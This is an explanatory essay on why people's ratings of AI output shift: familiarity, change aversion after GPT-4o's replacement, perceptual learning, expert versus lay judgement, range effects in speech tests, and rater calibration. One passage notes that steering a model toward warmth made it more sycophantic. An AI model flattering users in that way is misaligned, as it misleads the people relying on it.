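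In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai chatted once a week with a generic chatbot. In the first week, they rated it as intelligent as their own companion. They rated it 0.8 points lower in the second week, but only 0.2 points lower by the fourth. Dropout may explain part of this recovery, but it cannot explain most of it. The number of participants fell from 110 to 84, but only 11 people left after the second week, and they would have to have rated the chatbot about 5 points lower than everyone else to account for the recovery.

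Researchers can keep the same people in the sample throughout by analysing only those who finish the study, but the result then describes only people who were willing to continue. Akbulut and colleagues used this method, which left out about a tenth of those who completed the first session. The people left out may have been coming to like the chatbot less.

Dropout is potentially a much bigger problem outside experiments, where nobody pays people to return. A survey of current users will miss everyone who has given up on the product, so ratings will be highest after the most dissatisfied users have left.

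### Change aversion

The people in these studies were trying something new, but when a company replaces a system, its users also lose the old one. Sedley and Müller (2013), in *Minimizing Change Aversion for the Google Drive Launch*, define change aversion as the discomfort and anxiety people feel when something unfamiliar replaces something familiar. They exclude products that a person is getting for the first time, so if someone struggles with their first smartphone, the cause is bad design or excessive expectations, not change aversion.

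Sedley and Müller, who were user researchers at Google, base the idea partly on the mere-exposure effect, which favors the old version because users already know it. They also cite prospect theory, according to which people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Suppose a new version is better by 3 units in some ways and worse by 2 in others. Overall it is better by 1, but if losses count double, it feels worse by 1. The feeling should pass as users come to see the new version as their own.

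In the essay *Change aversion*, Sedley expects satisfaction to return to its old level or settle at a higher one after the initial drop if the change is a true improvement. If the change made the product worse, satisfaction will settle below its old level. Sedley warns companies not to use change aversion as an excuse for a worse product, and argues that tracking users' attitudes will distinguish a temporary reaction to change from a lasting problem with the product.

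Tracking attitudes is useful, but it shows the difference less clearly. Satisfaction can return to its old level because unhappy users left, the company fixed the new version, or people forgot what the old one did well. It can also stay low because users still resent how the company treated them, even if the product is better.

The evidence for the theory is also thin. When Google replaced its Docs List with Google Drive in 2012, it planned to warn users, explain the benefits and let people switch between the old and new versions. It continuously surveyed random samples of users about their satisfaction. Sedley and Müller report that people reacted much better than they had to redesigns without these measures, but they give no figures. But Drive may have been a better product than those redesigns, or a smaller change. Google also applied the measures together, so nobody can tell which of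 them helped. Sedley and Müller ask for controlled experiments, and for research on whether the people who answer such surveys are representative.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many furious users described the new model as "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Some complained that they had received no warning, and at first users could not switch back, which is the opposite of what Sedley recommends. OpenAI soon restored access to GPT-4o, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

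Complaints after a release can have causes other than change aversion. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used a language model to classify the sentiment of Reddit posts about AI systems. After the release of GPT-5, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points. After DeepSeek released R1, the share of negative posts about its models rose by 16 points, mainly because many new users ran into errors and downtime. A new version of a familiar system doesn't always provoke a backlash. After Anthropic released Claude 4, the share of negative posts about its models fell by 10.5 points.

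There is a good case that GPT-4o's users had lost something real. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and used a language model to sort the reasons people gave. Among the 22,879 posts with an explicit reason, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 31% mentioned GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies. Another 28% said that no alternative was equivalent, and 11% described help with work, study or creative projects that had grown out of long use. (The categories overlap.)

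These are different kinds of loss. If GPT-5 wrote worse fiction, novelists would still be worse off after they got used to its style. Other users lost know-how. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes one who called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business", and describes others who had carefully tuned their work to GPT-4o. Even if GPT-5 was the better model, these users lost something, because they had to rebuild routines that had worked. Someone new to both models who compared one answer from each might notice the weaker fiction but could not see the lost routines.

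The hashtag attracted people who wanted GPT-4o back, so these percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users in general. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments from just after the switch. One person found that GPT-5 struggled with reasoning, while another thought it sometimes surpassed GPT-4o.

The strength of the protest is also a poor measure of how good GPT-4o was. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* notes that research on companion apps supports interpreting the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Over the same period they felt less understood by the chatbot, and for 23% of them, liking fell while this sadness grew. People can evidently become more upset about losing a chatbot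 while enjoying it less. Still, grief is compatible with a sound judgement of quality, and many of the posts contained both.

Some of what users missed may have been bad for them. Steering Llama towards warmth also made it more sycophantic, and OpenAI presented it as an improvement that GPT-5 was less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Users could be right that GPT-5 gave them less of what they liked even if OpenAI was right to reduce it.

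Reddit posts offer indirect evidence on whether satisfaction recovered. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, complaints about forced upgrades and removed features declined and sentiment improved. They call this a partial recovery, with less hostility rather than more enthusiasm. GPT-5.1 was a different model, and OpenAI may have fixed what people disliked, so the improvement isn't evidence that they got used to GPT-5. Posts also aren't ratings, and people who had left in disgust may have stopped posting.

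The number of #keep4o posts peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement, six months after GPT-5 arrived. This is weak evidence against the idea that users only needed time to get used to GPT-5, because the people who objected most may not have used it much during those months. OpenAI had given them back GPT-4o, so they had little reason to switch. The people who used GPT-5 regularly were more likely to be those who had accepted it from the start.

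## When raters lack the skill to judge a new kind of output

The people who missed GPT-4o could read GPT-5's replies and say what they disliked about them. Some new kinds of output are harder to rate because people can't yet make out what a voice is saying or see what a move in a game is for. Practice may raise their ratings by helping them perceive or understand the output, even if they don't enjoy it any more than before.

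Suppose raters can hardly tell good examples of a new kind of output from bad ones, and give them average ratings of 3.1 and 2.9. If the raters only grow to like this kind of output, both averages might rise, to 3.5 and 3.3. If they learn to judge it, the average for good examples might rise to 3.9 while the average for bad ones falls to 2.1. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, the overall average would stay at 3.0, and a developer who tracked only that number would conclude that nothing had changed.

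### Learning to hear synthetic speech

The speech synthesisers of the 1980s generated sound from rules about spelling and pronunciation, and people found them hard to understand. According to *A nap consolidates generalized perceptual learning*, such a program might make "bit" sound more like "bat".

Schwab, Nusbaum and Pisoni (1985), in *Some Effects of Training on the Perception of Synthetic Speech*, tested whether training helps people understand synthetic speech. One group of listeners trained on synthetic speech, a second trained on a human voice, and a third had no training. The three groups understood synthetic speech equally well at the start. Afterwards, the group trained on it recognised far more words than the other two. Heald and Nusbaum (2014), in *Speech perception as an active cognitive process*, report that eight days of training with feedback raised that group's score from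 about 20% of words to about 70%. The listeners never heard the same word twice, so they must have learned something general about the voice. Six months later, with no further practice, they did about as well.

The group that trained on a human voice had just as much practice at the tasks, so getting better at taking tests can't explain the gain. A change in how people used a rating scale can't explain it either, because the researchers counted correct words.

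The 20% score partly reflected a real deficiency in the synthesiser. If a human voice would have scored close to 100%, the synthesiser fell about 80 points short on the first day, and 50 of those points came from the listeners' inexperience. The other 30 were still missing after eight days, though more practice might have recovered some of them. The later score matters more for a blind person who uses a reading machine every day, while 20% is the right figure for someone who hears a recorded announcement once.

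What people practise on affects what they learn. Greenspan, Nusbaum and Pisoni (1988), in *Perceptual Learning of Synthetic Speech Produced by Rule*, gave some listeners new material every day and others the same list repeatedly. Both groups improved equally on new speech when the repeated list was long, but when it was shorter, the listeners who repeated it did worse than those who had varied practice. Training on single words helped only with single words, while training on sentences helped with both. Rosson (1985), in *Listener training for speech-output applications*, let listeners hear only some of the sounds of English from a synthesiser. They got better at understanding synthetic speech in general, but improved most on the sounds they had heard.

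Raters who warm up on the same five outputs may therefore become good judges of those five. Most people who rate AI output also never find out whether they were right, whereas Schwab's listeners got feedback throughout. (How organisers train raters is a subject of its own.)

### Move 37

Games provide a different kind of feedback, because they end with a winner. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players use shoulder hits to press the opponent's stones towards the edge, and normally play them closer to it than the fifth line. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that this one seemed to give Lee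 territory instead of limiting it.

One commentator found AlphaGo's move 37 very strange, and another thought it was a mistake. A reader commenting on the forum post *What was so great about move 37* describes the commentators going from "misclick" to "this is known to be bad" to "huh whadda ya know". After the match, DeepMind put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000, in a statement that History of Information reproduces.

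The move turned out to connect distant parts of the board and support several weak groups of stones at once. AlphaGo won the game, but winning a game of more than 200 moves is poor evidence that any one of them was good. For example, AlphaGo lost the fourth game after replying badly to Lee's celebrated move 78, and the audience was ecstatic. Stronger programs have since found that the move should not have worked and that AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it.

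Move 37 has held up better. KataGo, a later and much stronger program, would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played in the same place, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). KataGo can make mistakes, but it evaluates moves better than any person does. The Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo needed a two-stone head start to win two of three games against it in 2026, as Lantz describes in *Go lives*.

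Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, didn't know what to make of move 37 at first either. But he said that after about ten seconds he saw how it fitted with the 18 black stones already on the board, according to a news report reposted on cur.at. Fan had an expert's skill, and he also had more experience of AlphaGo than almost anyone, having lost five games to it the previous October and then spent months advising its developers. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that an expert who has met a strange style before can see its point quickly.

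### What players learned from the machines

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for a lasting change in how professionals play Go. They used a Go program to compare 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021 with the alternatives it rated best. The quality of human moves rose significantly after programs became stronger than people. Players also made more moves that no one had tried before in the same situation, and these new moves were more closely associated with good play than in earlier decades.

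So the players who had judged AlphaGo's style changed their own. The study can't show how much of this change came from understanding, because a professional who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score well when a similar program grades their play. The study also had no comparison group of professionals who had never seen AI play, so other changes in training may have contributed.

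Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, tested learning more directly. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept the ideas that were rare in human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of the program, reasoning that people would have little use for an idea no student could learn.

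Four top grandmasters then solved chess positions that illustrated the ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, and solved new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, although nobody had explained the ideas to them in words.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it's hard to rule out that they had simply warmed up or got easier positions at the end. But the researchers asked the grandmasters to find the moves, not to say how much they liked them, so the gain is some evidence that experts can learn to understand machine play that was foreign to them. The gain may not extend to weaker players, who would have less knowledge to build on.

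### Strange moves that were simply bad

Hassabis (2026), who runs DeepMind, describes move 37 in *From games to biology and beyond* as the single creative play that demonstrated AI's potential. People remember move 37 because it worked, so the story is a poor guide to what a developer should do when experts dislike a strange output.

AlphaGo played other strange moves in the same match. After Lee's move 78, it made a series of inaccurate moves that both looked bad and were bad. In the fifth game, it made an early move that, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), looked like a mistake but may have been a creative new idea. Hassabis, however, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake because it hadn't learned a standard technique, though it went on to win.

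The figure of 1 in 10,000 can also mislead, because a move's rarity among human players is no reason to think it is good. When AlphaGo played move 37, more than 300 points on the board were still empty, and most would have been terrible moves that a professional would never have considered. A much better reason to take move 37 seriously was that AlphaGo had already beaten Fan five times and Lee once.

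Unskilled rejection is weak evidence, but it still counts against an output. Suppose that 5% of a system's strange outputs are really good, and that experts reject 60% of those and 95% of the rest. After an expert rejects an output, the chance that it is good falls from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 3%

These experts reject more than half of the good outputs, but their dislike of an output is still no reason to release it. If they rejected good and bad outputs equally often, the chance that a rejected output is good would stay at 5%. A rejection would raise that chance only if they rejected good outputs more often than bad ones, and people who argue that "the experts hated move 37 too" are assuming something like that.

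### Novel research, before and after anyone does it

Research proposals are a harder case than Go because the result arrives years later, if at all. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real competition for medical research funding. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned, anonymous proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores. A proposal counted as more novel the more it combined topics that earlier papers had not combined.

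Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which may reflect a penalty for unfamiliarity. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, so knowing a subject well doesn't necessarily make a rater generous. Specialists may see flaws that others miss, or they may hold their own field to a higher standard.

The experiment can't show whether the reviewers were wrong about the novel proposals, because nobody knows what the unfunded projects would have found. There may be good reasons why most untried combinations of topics haven't been pursued.

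With AI-generated ideas, novelty had the opposite effect. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 specialists in language technology each wrote a research idea, and an AI system generated ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 specialists scored them without knowing which were AI-generated. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Reviewers also found the AI ideas more exciting.

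A novelty score depends on what the reviewer has read. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked experts to look specifically for copying in 50 AI-generated research documents and found that 24% closely matched or borrowed heavily from existing work. Reviewers who didn't know the earlier work would think these ideas were original, so missing knowledge can raise a rating as well as lower it.

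In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out an idea from either a human or an AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed blind. After this work, scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

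The reviewers had new information and had not spent weeks getting used to the AI ideas, so this isn't a novelty effect in the usual sense. A plan can sound exciting on paper but need a dataset that is impossible to get, or do no better than a simple method. The first ratings missed a real deficiency that more exposure to the written ideas might never have revealed. There were only 43 projects, and the ideas came from a system built in 2024, so the result is better evidence about the limits of early ratings than about what current models can propose.

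Experts may not be very good at this task, whatever kind of idea they are judging. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced 120 published management articles to short pitches without methods or results. They asked 48 editors and editorial board members which of four tiers of journal had published each one. Excluding ties, the majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual experts barely agreed with one another.

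A small language model that Gong and colleagues trained on past publications got 59.2% right, so the pitches evidently contained clues that the editors did not use. But a journal's tier is a proxy for quality, as the researchers say, and a model could do well by learning which topics are in fashion. They call what the model learned "scientific taste", though it might equally be familiarity with what a field is used to.

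### Expert and lay readers of AI fiction

Fiction raises the same doubt about expertise, and no experiment can check the ratings afterwards. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes compete with AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang.

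Some AI passages came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old and were given only instructions and examples. Others came from a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on one author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

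| How often readers chose the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, for writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, for matching the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, for writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, for matching the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted AI are converted from published odds ratios. The paper divides the odds of choosing an AI passage by the odds of choosing a human one, so if readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds ratio is (p/(1 − p))². The trained writers' odds ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore means a p of about 27%. They chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI passage, though the odds ratio could be misread as an eightfold preference.

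In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 expert judges preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, but preferred AI writing in 62% of cases after the AI was fine-tuned. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing in both conditions.

A developer testing prompted models would have reached opposite conclusions about quality depending on which group they asked. Both groups preferred the AI when the models were fine-tuned, though general readers still did so by a wider margin.

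### Discernment or attachment to a tradition

The trained writers plausibly saw something the general readers could not. They agreed with one another much more about the quality of the prompted passages than the general readers did (0.41 against 0.08, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Their reasons were also more specific. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax, while the general readers tended to say that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow. The trained writers also changed their verdict when the writing changed. People who simply preferred human work would have had no reason to do that in a blind test.

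But people with similar training can agree because they share a taste. Heald and Nusbaum describe an experiment in which Francis and colleagues made artificial syllables with one acoustic cue that pointed to one consonant and a second cue that pointed to another. They gave some listeners feedback that treated the first cue as correct, and gave others feedback that treated the second as correct. Each group learned to hear the consonant it had been rewarded for hearing, and applied this to new syllables. Listeners within a group would have agreed closely with one another, but where the cues conflicted, only the feedback made their answers correct.

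Creative-writing programmes may teach real discernment, a set of conventions, or some of each. The judges' change of verdict after fine-tuning is consistent with all three. Fine-tuning on an author's books presumably made the passages better, and it certainly made them more like the published literary fiction the judges had spent years reading. The task was to imitate famous authors, which also favoured tradition. No passage in the experiment was good in a way unfamiliar to literary readers.

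The trained writers may also have recognised which passages were AI-written. A detection program identified 97% of the prompted AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the more detectable a prompted passage was, the less often the trained writers chose it. Clichés and other measured features of style accounted for only 16.4% of that relationship. The rest could reflect unmeasured flaws or a dislike of anything that sounded like AI.

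In interviews, the writers learned that they had preferred some AI passages. Many then doubted their ability to recognise good writing, and some began to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of the quality of the prose. They may have changed their standard to protect a tradition. They may also have believed this all along and never needed to say it, because until recently all good prose was written by people.

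The general readers aren't wrong to like what is easy to follow, and a publisher who wants to sell a thriller should probably listen to them. Their low agreement may reflect varied tastes as much as missing skill. Across all their choices, they consistently favoured the AI passages for quality, so those choices weren't purely random.

In Go, the expert commentators were attached to familiar moves but also had the skill to judge unfamiliar ones. They had learned that a shoulder hit on the fifth line was bad, but their training also let them work out within the hour that this one wasn't, as they kept seeing evidence against their first reaction in the game. A reader who dismisses an unusual story gets no such correction, so it's much harder to tell whether the verdict comes from attachment to the familiar or from discernment.

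### Proofs that a computer can check

These questions are easier to separate in mathematics than in fiction. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the field's most famous open problems. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s.

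It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both have more terms but still differ only in their signs. Even so, a large determinant can be calculated quickly, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. The new proofs show that no such method exists for the permanent.

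Both proofs also have versions in Lean, a language that people or AI systems can use to write mathematics as computer code. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how odd the argument looks, who wrote it, or how many similar proofs the checker has processed. If a mathematician finds a checked proof bizarre, that is no longer evidence that it is wrong.

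People still have to check that the statement in the code is the theorem they care about. That takes skill, because a small mistake in a definition can make a deep question trivial. But a definition is usually far shorter than a proof, so people have to judge only a few steps instead of hundreds.

The checker does not test whether anyone can follow the proof or learn anything from it. The same problem arose in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking far more cases than a person could. William Thurston (1994) argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the controversy that followed arose because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about it.

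AI has made it easier for people to put their names to mathematics they don't understand. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, give this as a reason for their experimental 2027 rules. Every submission must now include a video in which an author explains the work. A proof checker couldn't replace the video, because it tests the argument and not whether the author understands it.

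A theorem's importance is separate from the readability of its proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the result the most important of the year in the field, at least for now, but a reader can agree with him and still find the proofs unreadable.

When mathematicians compare two correct proofs of the same theorem, they can't prefer one because the other is wrong or proves something less important. Raters can rarely compare essays or stories this way. Mathematicians may prefer a proof because it is shorter, because its methods will help with other problems, or because it resembles the proofs they learned from. Only the last reason is a matter of familiarity, and it may well fade as they read more proofs by machines.

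## Comparison standards, rater training and calibration

Skilled raters still have to decide what deserves a 3 and what deserves a 5. They base that standard on their instructions and on what they have encountered before, including the other items in the test. If the standard shifts, the score of an unchanged output shifts too. That change can be mistaken for raters getting used to the output, or noticing a flaw they had missed.

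### Old voices in a new test

Speech researchers can study familiarity and novelty effects well because they keep old recordings and can play them to new listeners. In the Blizzard Challenge, which began in 2005, teams build synthetic voices from the same data and listeners score the results. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) combined recordings from six of these contests, three contests for software that makes one speaker sound like another, and some voices from the open-source toolkit ESPnet in a single test. The test covered 187 systems, counting natural speech as a system. Each of 304 listeners heard one recording from every system and scored it from 1 to 5.

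Within each contest, systems with higher old averages also tended to have higher new ones, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.99. But the typical shift in scores (the root mean square) was 0.09 points for the ESPnet voices and 0.77 for one of the voice-conversion contests. A correlation is unaffected by a shift that all the systems share, so it would still be 1 if every voice in a contest lost 0.7 points.

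Cooper and Yamagishi attribute the shifts to the new context, but the listeners were also new. They were native speakers of Japanese rating English, and they may have judged the same flaws more harshly or more leniently than the original listeners did.

Comparisons within the big test can mislead too. The best Blizzard system of 2016 averaged 3.63, the same as the best of 2008 and significantly below the best of 2013. Speech technology had not got worse. This pattern probably arose because the teams worked with a different speaker's recordings each time, and listeners prefer some speakers to others. Listeners even preferred one contest's natural recordings of a speaker to another contest's recordings of the same person, apparently because the audio was cleaner.

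### Range-equalising bias

Listeners tend to spread their scores over the whole scale, however good or bad the items are. Researchers call this range-equalising bias and compare the scale to a rubber ruler. Cooper and Yamagishi measured it in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) by removing the weaker systems from their earlier test in stages. They ranked the 187 systems by their original average scores and kept the best 93, then the best 46, 23 and 11. Two hundred new listeners each took one of these four tests.

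Listeners who heard only the top 11 systems gave many 1s, although nobody in the original test had given a 1 to any recording from those systems. The system that came last among the 11 fell by 1.28 points, from about 4.1 to about 2.8. Listeners still didn't use the scale evenly, and high scores remained more common than low ones.

One can picture a listener who compromises between a fixed standard and the range of items in the test:

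score = (1 − w) q + w [1 + 4(q − L)/(H − L)]

Here q is the score an output would get in a test with the full range of quality, L and H are the values of q for the worst and best items present, and w is how far the listener stretches the scale. If L is 1 and H is 5, the score is q. Suppose, with invented numbers, that w is 0.5, L is 3.6 and H is 4.6. An output with a q of 3.92 then gets 3.1, and one with a q of 4.20 gets 3.8. The gap of 0.7 in the running example could therefore be a difference of less than 0.3 in q, magnified because the test included only good items.

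The magnification can be useful. Of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems, only two differed significantly in the original test, compared with 25 in the narrowest test. The order of the 11 also changed a good deal, and their new scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original ones. The systems that swapped places had not differed significantly in the original test. Rankings seem to hold across contexts when the differences between systems are large, but the order of close systems can easily change.

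The narrower range may not explain the whole fall in scores, because the new listeners, unlike the original ones, were native speakers of English. One system had already lost 1.05 points in the new test that narrowed the range least, which still contained 93 systems. Comparing the new tests with each other gives a clearer estimate of the effect of range. The system that lost 1.28 points among 11 systems had lost 0.89 among 23, so the last narrowing lowered its score by about 0.4 points. Even that estimate is uncertain, because only 24 people took the 11-system test. *Are we using enough listeners?*, by Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter, reanalysed the 2013 Blizzard scores and recommended at least 30 listeners and 150 judgements for each average.

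*Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) extended the quality range upward by testing leading systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. The better voices also pushed the old systems' scores closer together. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the three old systems kept their order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared.

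ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* describes a follow-up by the same researchers, in which scores changed when either better or worse systems were present. They suggest using MUSHRA instead, a test in which listeners score several versions together, including a high-quality reference and at least one fixed comparison sample, or anchor. This helps, but Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which MUSHRA scores still changed with the mix of good and bad samples, even though the anchors stayed the same.

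### What a fall in an old system's score can mean

Google's speech synthesiser Tacotron 2 received a mean opinion score of 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi note this apparent decline but say the three scores are not comparable, because the listeners, sentences and training data all differed.

When the recordings are identical, as in the Blizzard experiment, a fall in ratings could mean that the other voices in the test were better, that these listeners were harsher, or that everyday experience of synthetic speech has raised people's expectations. It can't mean that the system has got worse, and it's poor evidence that people have grown tired of the voice, since many of the new listeners may never have heard it.

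Some evidence about everyday experience comes from *MOS vs. AB*, in which Camp, Kenter and colleagues repeated 113 of Google's listening tests within about a year of the originals, with the same questions and recordings. Each of their MOS tests contained a single system, so the score could not be affected by better or worse systems in the same test. The average change was 0.015 points, with a margin of error of 0.021. Expectations evidently don't shift much in a year, so the modern voices in the Blizzard test are a more likely cause of the one-point drop. But a change too small to notice in one year could add up over nine years.

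When an old voice scores lower among modern ones, the score may be accurate, because the voice will disappoint customers who hear better ones every day. A company deciding whether to replace it should test it against today's alternatives. A company that wants to know whether its latest update helped needs to play the old and new versions to the same listeners. Camp and colleagues found that such direct comparisons were more repeatable than subtracting the averages of two separate tests. The correlation between the original results and the repeats was 0.975 for direct comparisons and 0.835 for subtraction.

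### Training raters to share a standard

Organisers calibrate raters so that their standards depend less on which other items are in the test. They usually start with written criteria for each score. They add anchor examples, which are outputs with an agreed score, so that a rater can see what a 2 looks like. Raters then practise on further examples and learn how far their scores were from the agreed ones. During the actual rating, organisers mix in reference items with known scores to catch raters whose standards have changed.

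Much of the research on rater training comes from job appraisals. At first, psychologists trained raters to avoid common errors, such as giving everyone high marks. These errors became rarer, but the ratings became hardly more accurate. Someone who has learned to spread out their scores will do so even when the people they are rating are equally good.

Frame-of-reference training, which psychologists proposed in 1981, teaches raters what good and bad performance look like. A typical session lasts about 45 minutes:

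1. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality that raters will score, along with the descriptions on the scale.
2. The trainer describes behaviour at different levels. A manager who states the purpose of a meeting and asks for the employee's views, for instance, is showing leadership.
3. The raters watch a practice video of someone who does well on some qualities and badly on others, and score each quality separately.
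4. They put their scores on a whiteboard and discuss why they differ.
5. The trainer gives the target score for each quality, which usually comes from experts, and explains the reasons for it.

A practice item for AI summaries might be a well-written summary that gets a date wrong. A rater who gave it top marks for accuracy would learn to judge accuracy separately from how much they enjoyed reading it.

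*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled the early experiments on frame-of-reference training and three other kinds of rater training. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. One of the largest gains was in differential accuracy, which measures how well a rater's scores for different people on the same quality correlate with experts' scores. Because a correlation ignores constant shifts, a rater can do well on this measure while scoring everyone a point too low.

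Rater training may improve accuracy through practice rather than explanation. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) compared the components of the training with a more rigorous control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice at rating improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings strengthened the effect. Teaching raters the standards made them agree more with one another but did not add to their accuracy.

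Rater training does not always measurably improve ratings. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' stitches and knots, and found no significant effect. The surgeons may already have been good at judging this work, or the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

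AI developers probably have more to gain than surgeons do. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that companies that mark large exams employ big pools of experienced raters, whereas AI developers often hire crowd workers or temporary experts. One erratic rater can distort the results much more in a small pool.

### Making two raters' scores comparable

Training rarely makes raters identical, so statisticians also adjust the scores afterwards, usually with the many-facet Rasch model. For a single criterion, its formula shortens to

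log-odds of the higher score = item quality − rater severity − step difficulty

At 0, two neighbouring scores such as 3 and 4 are equally likely. At 1, the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one, and at −1 the reverse is true.

Suppose the four steps on a 5-point scale have difficulties of −3, −1, 1 and 3. Rater A is lenient, with a severity of −1, and rater B is harsh, with a severity of 1. Both score an output with a quality of 1. The log-odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are the output's quality minus the rater's severity minus the step's difficulty, which is 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1 for A and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for B. A is therefore more likely to give a 4 than a 3, while B is more likely to give a 3. Across all four steps, the output's expected score is about 4.0 from A and 3.0 from B.

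Now suppose that A scores only system X, which averages 4.0, and B scores only system Y, which averages 3.5. Both raters also scored a shared set of outputs, to which A gave an average of 3.5 and B an average of 2.5. Under the model, severities of −1 for A and 1 for B would produce that difference. If each system's outputs are all equally good, adjusting for severity gives X a quality of 1 and Y a quality of 2. A rater of average severity would have given X about 3.5 and Y about 4.0, so the ranking reverses.

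Without the shared set of outputs, A's high scores could come from a lenient rater or a good system, and no calculation could distinguish the two. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore advise developers to collect several ratings of each output and make sure that raters' assignments overlap.

Some raters also use less of the scale than others. One of the 15 raters of the OpenAI summaries seemed to keep to the middle much more than the rest. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish gave each rater a separate set of step difficulties, so their version of the model could treat a 6 from a rater who rarely leaves the middle differently from a 6 from a rater who often gives 6s.

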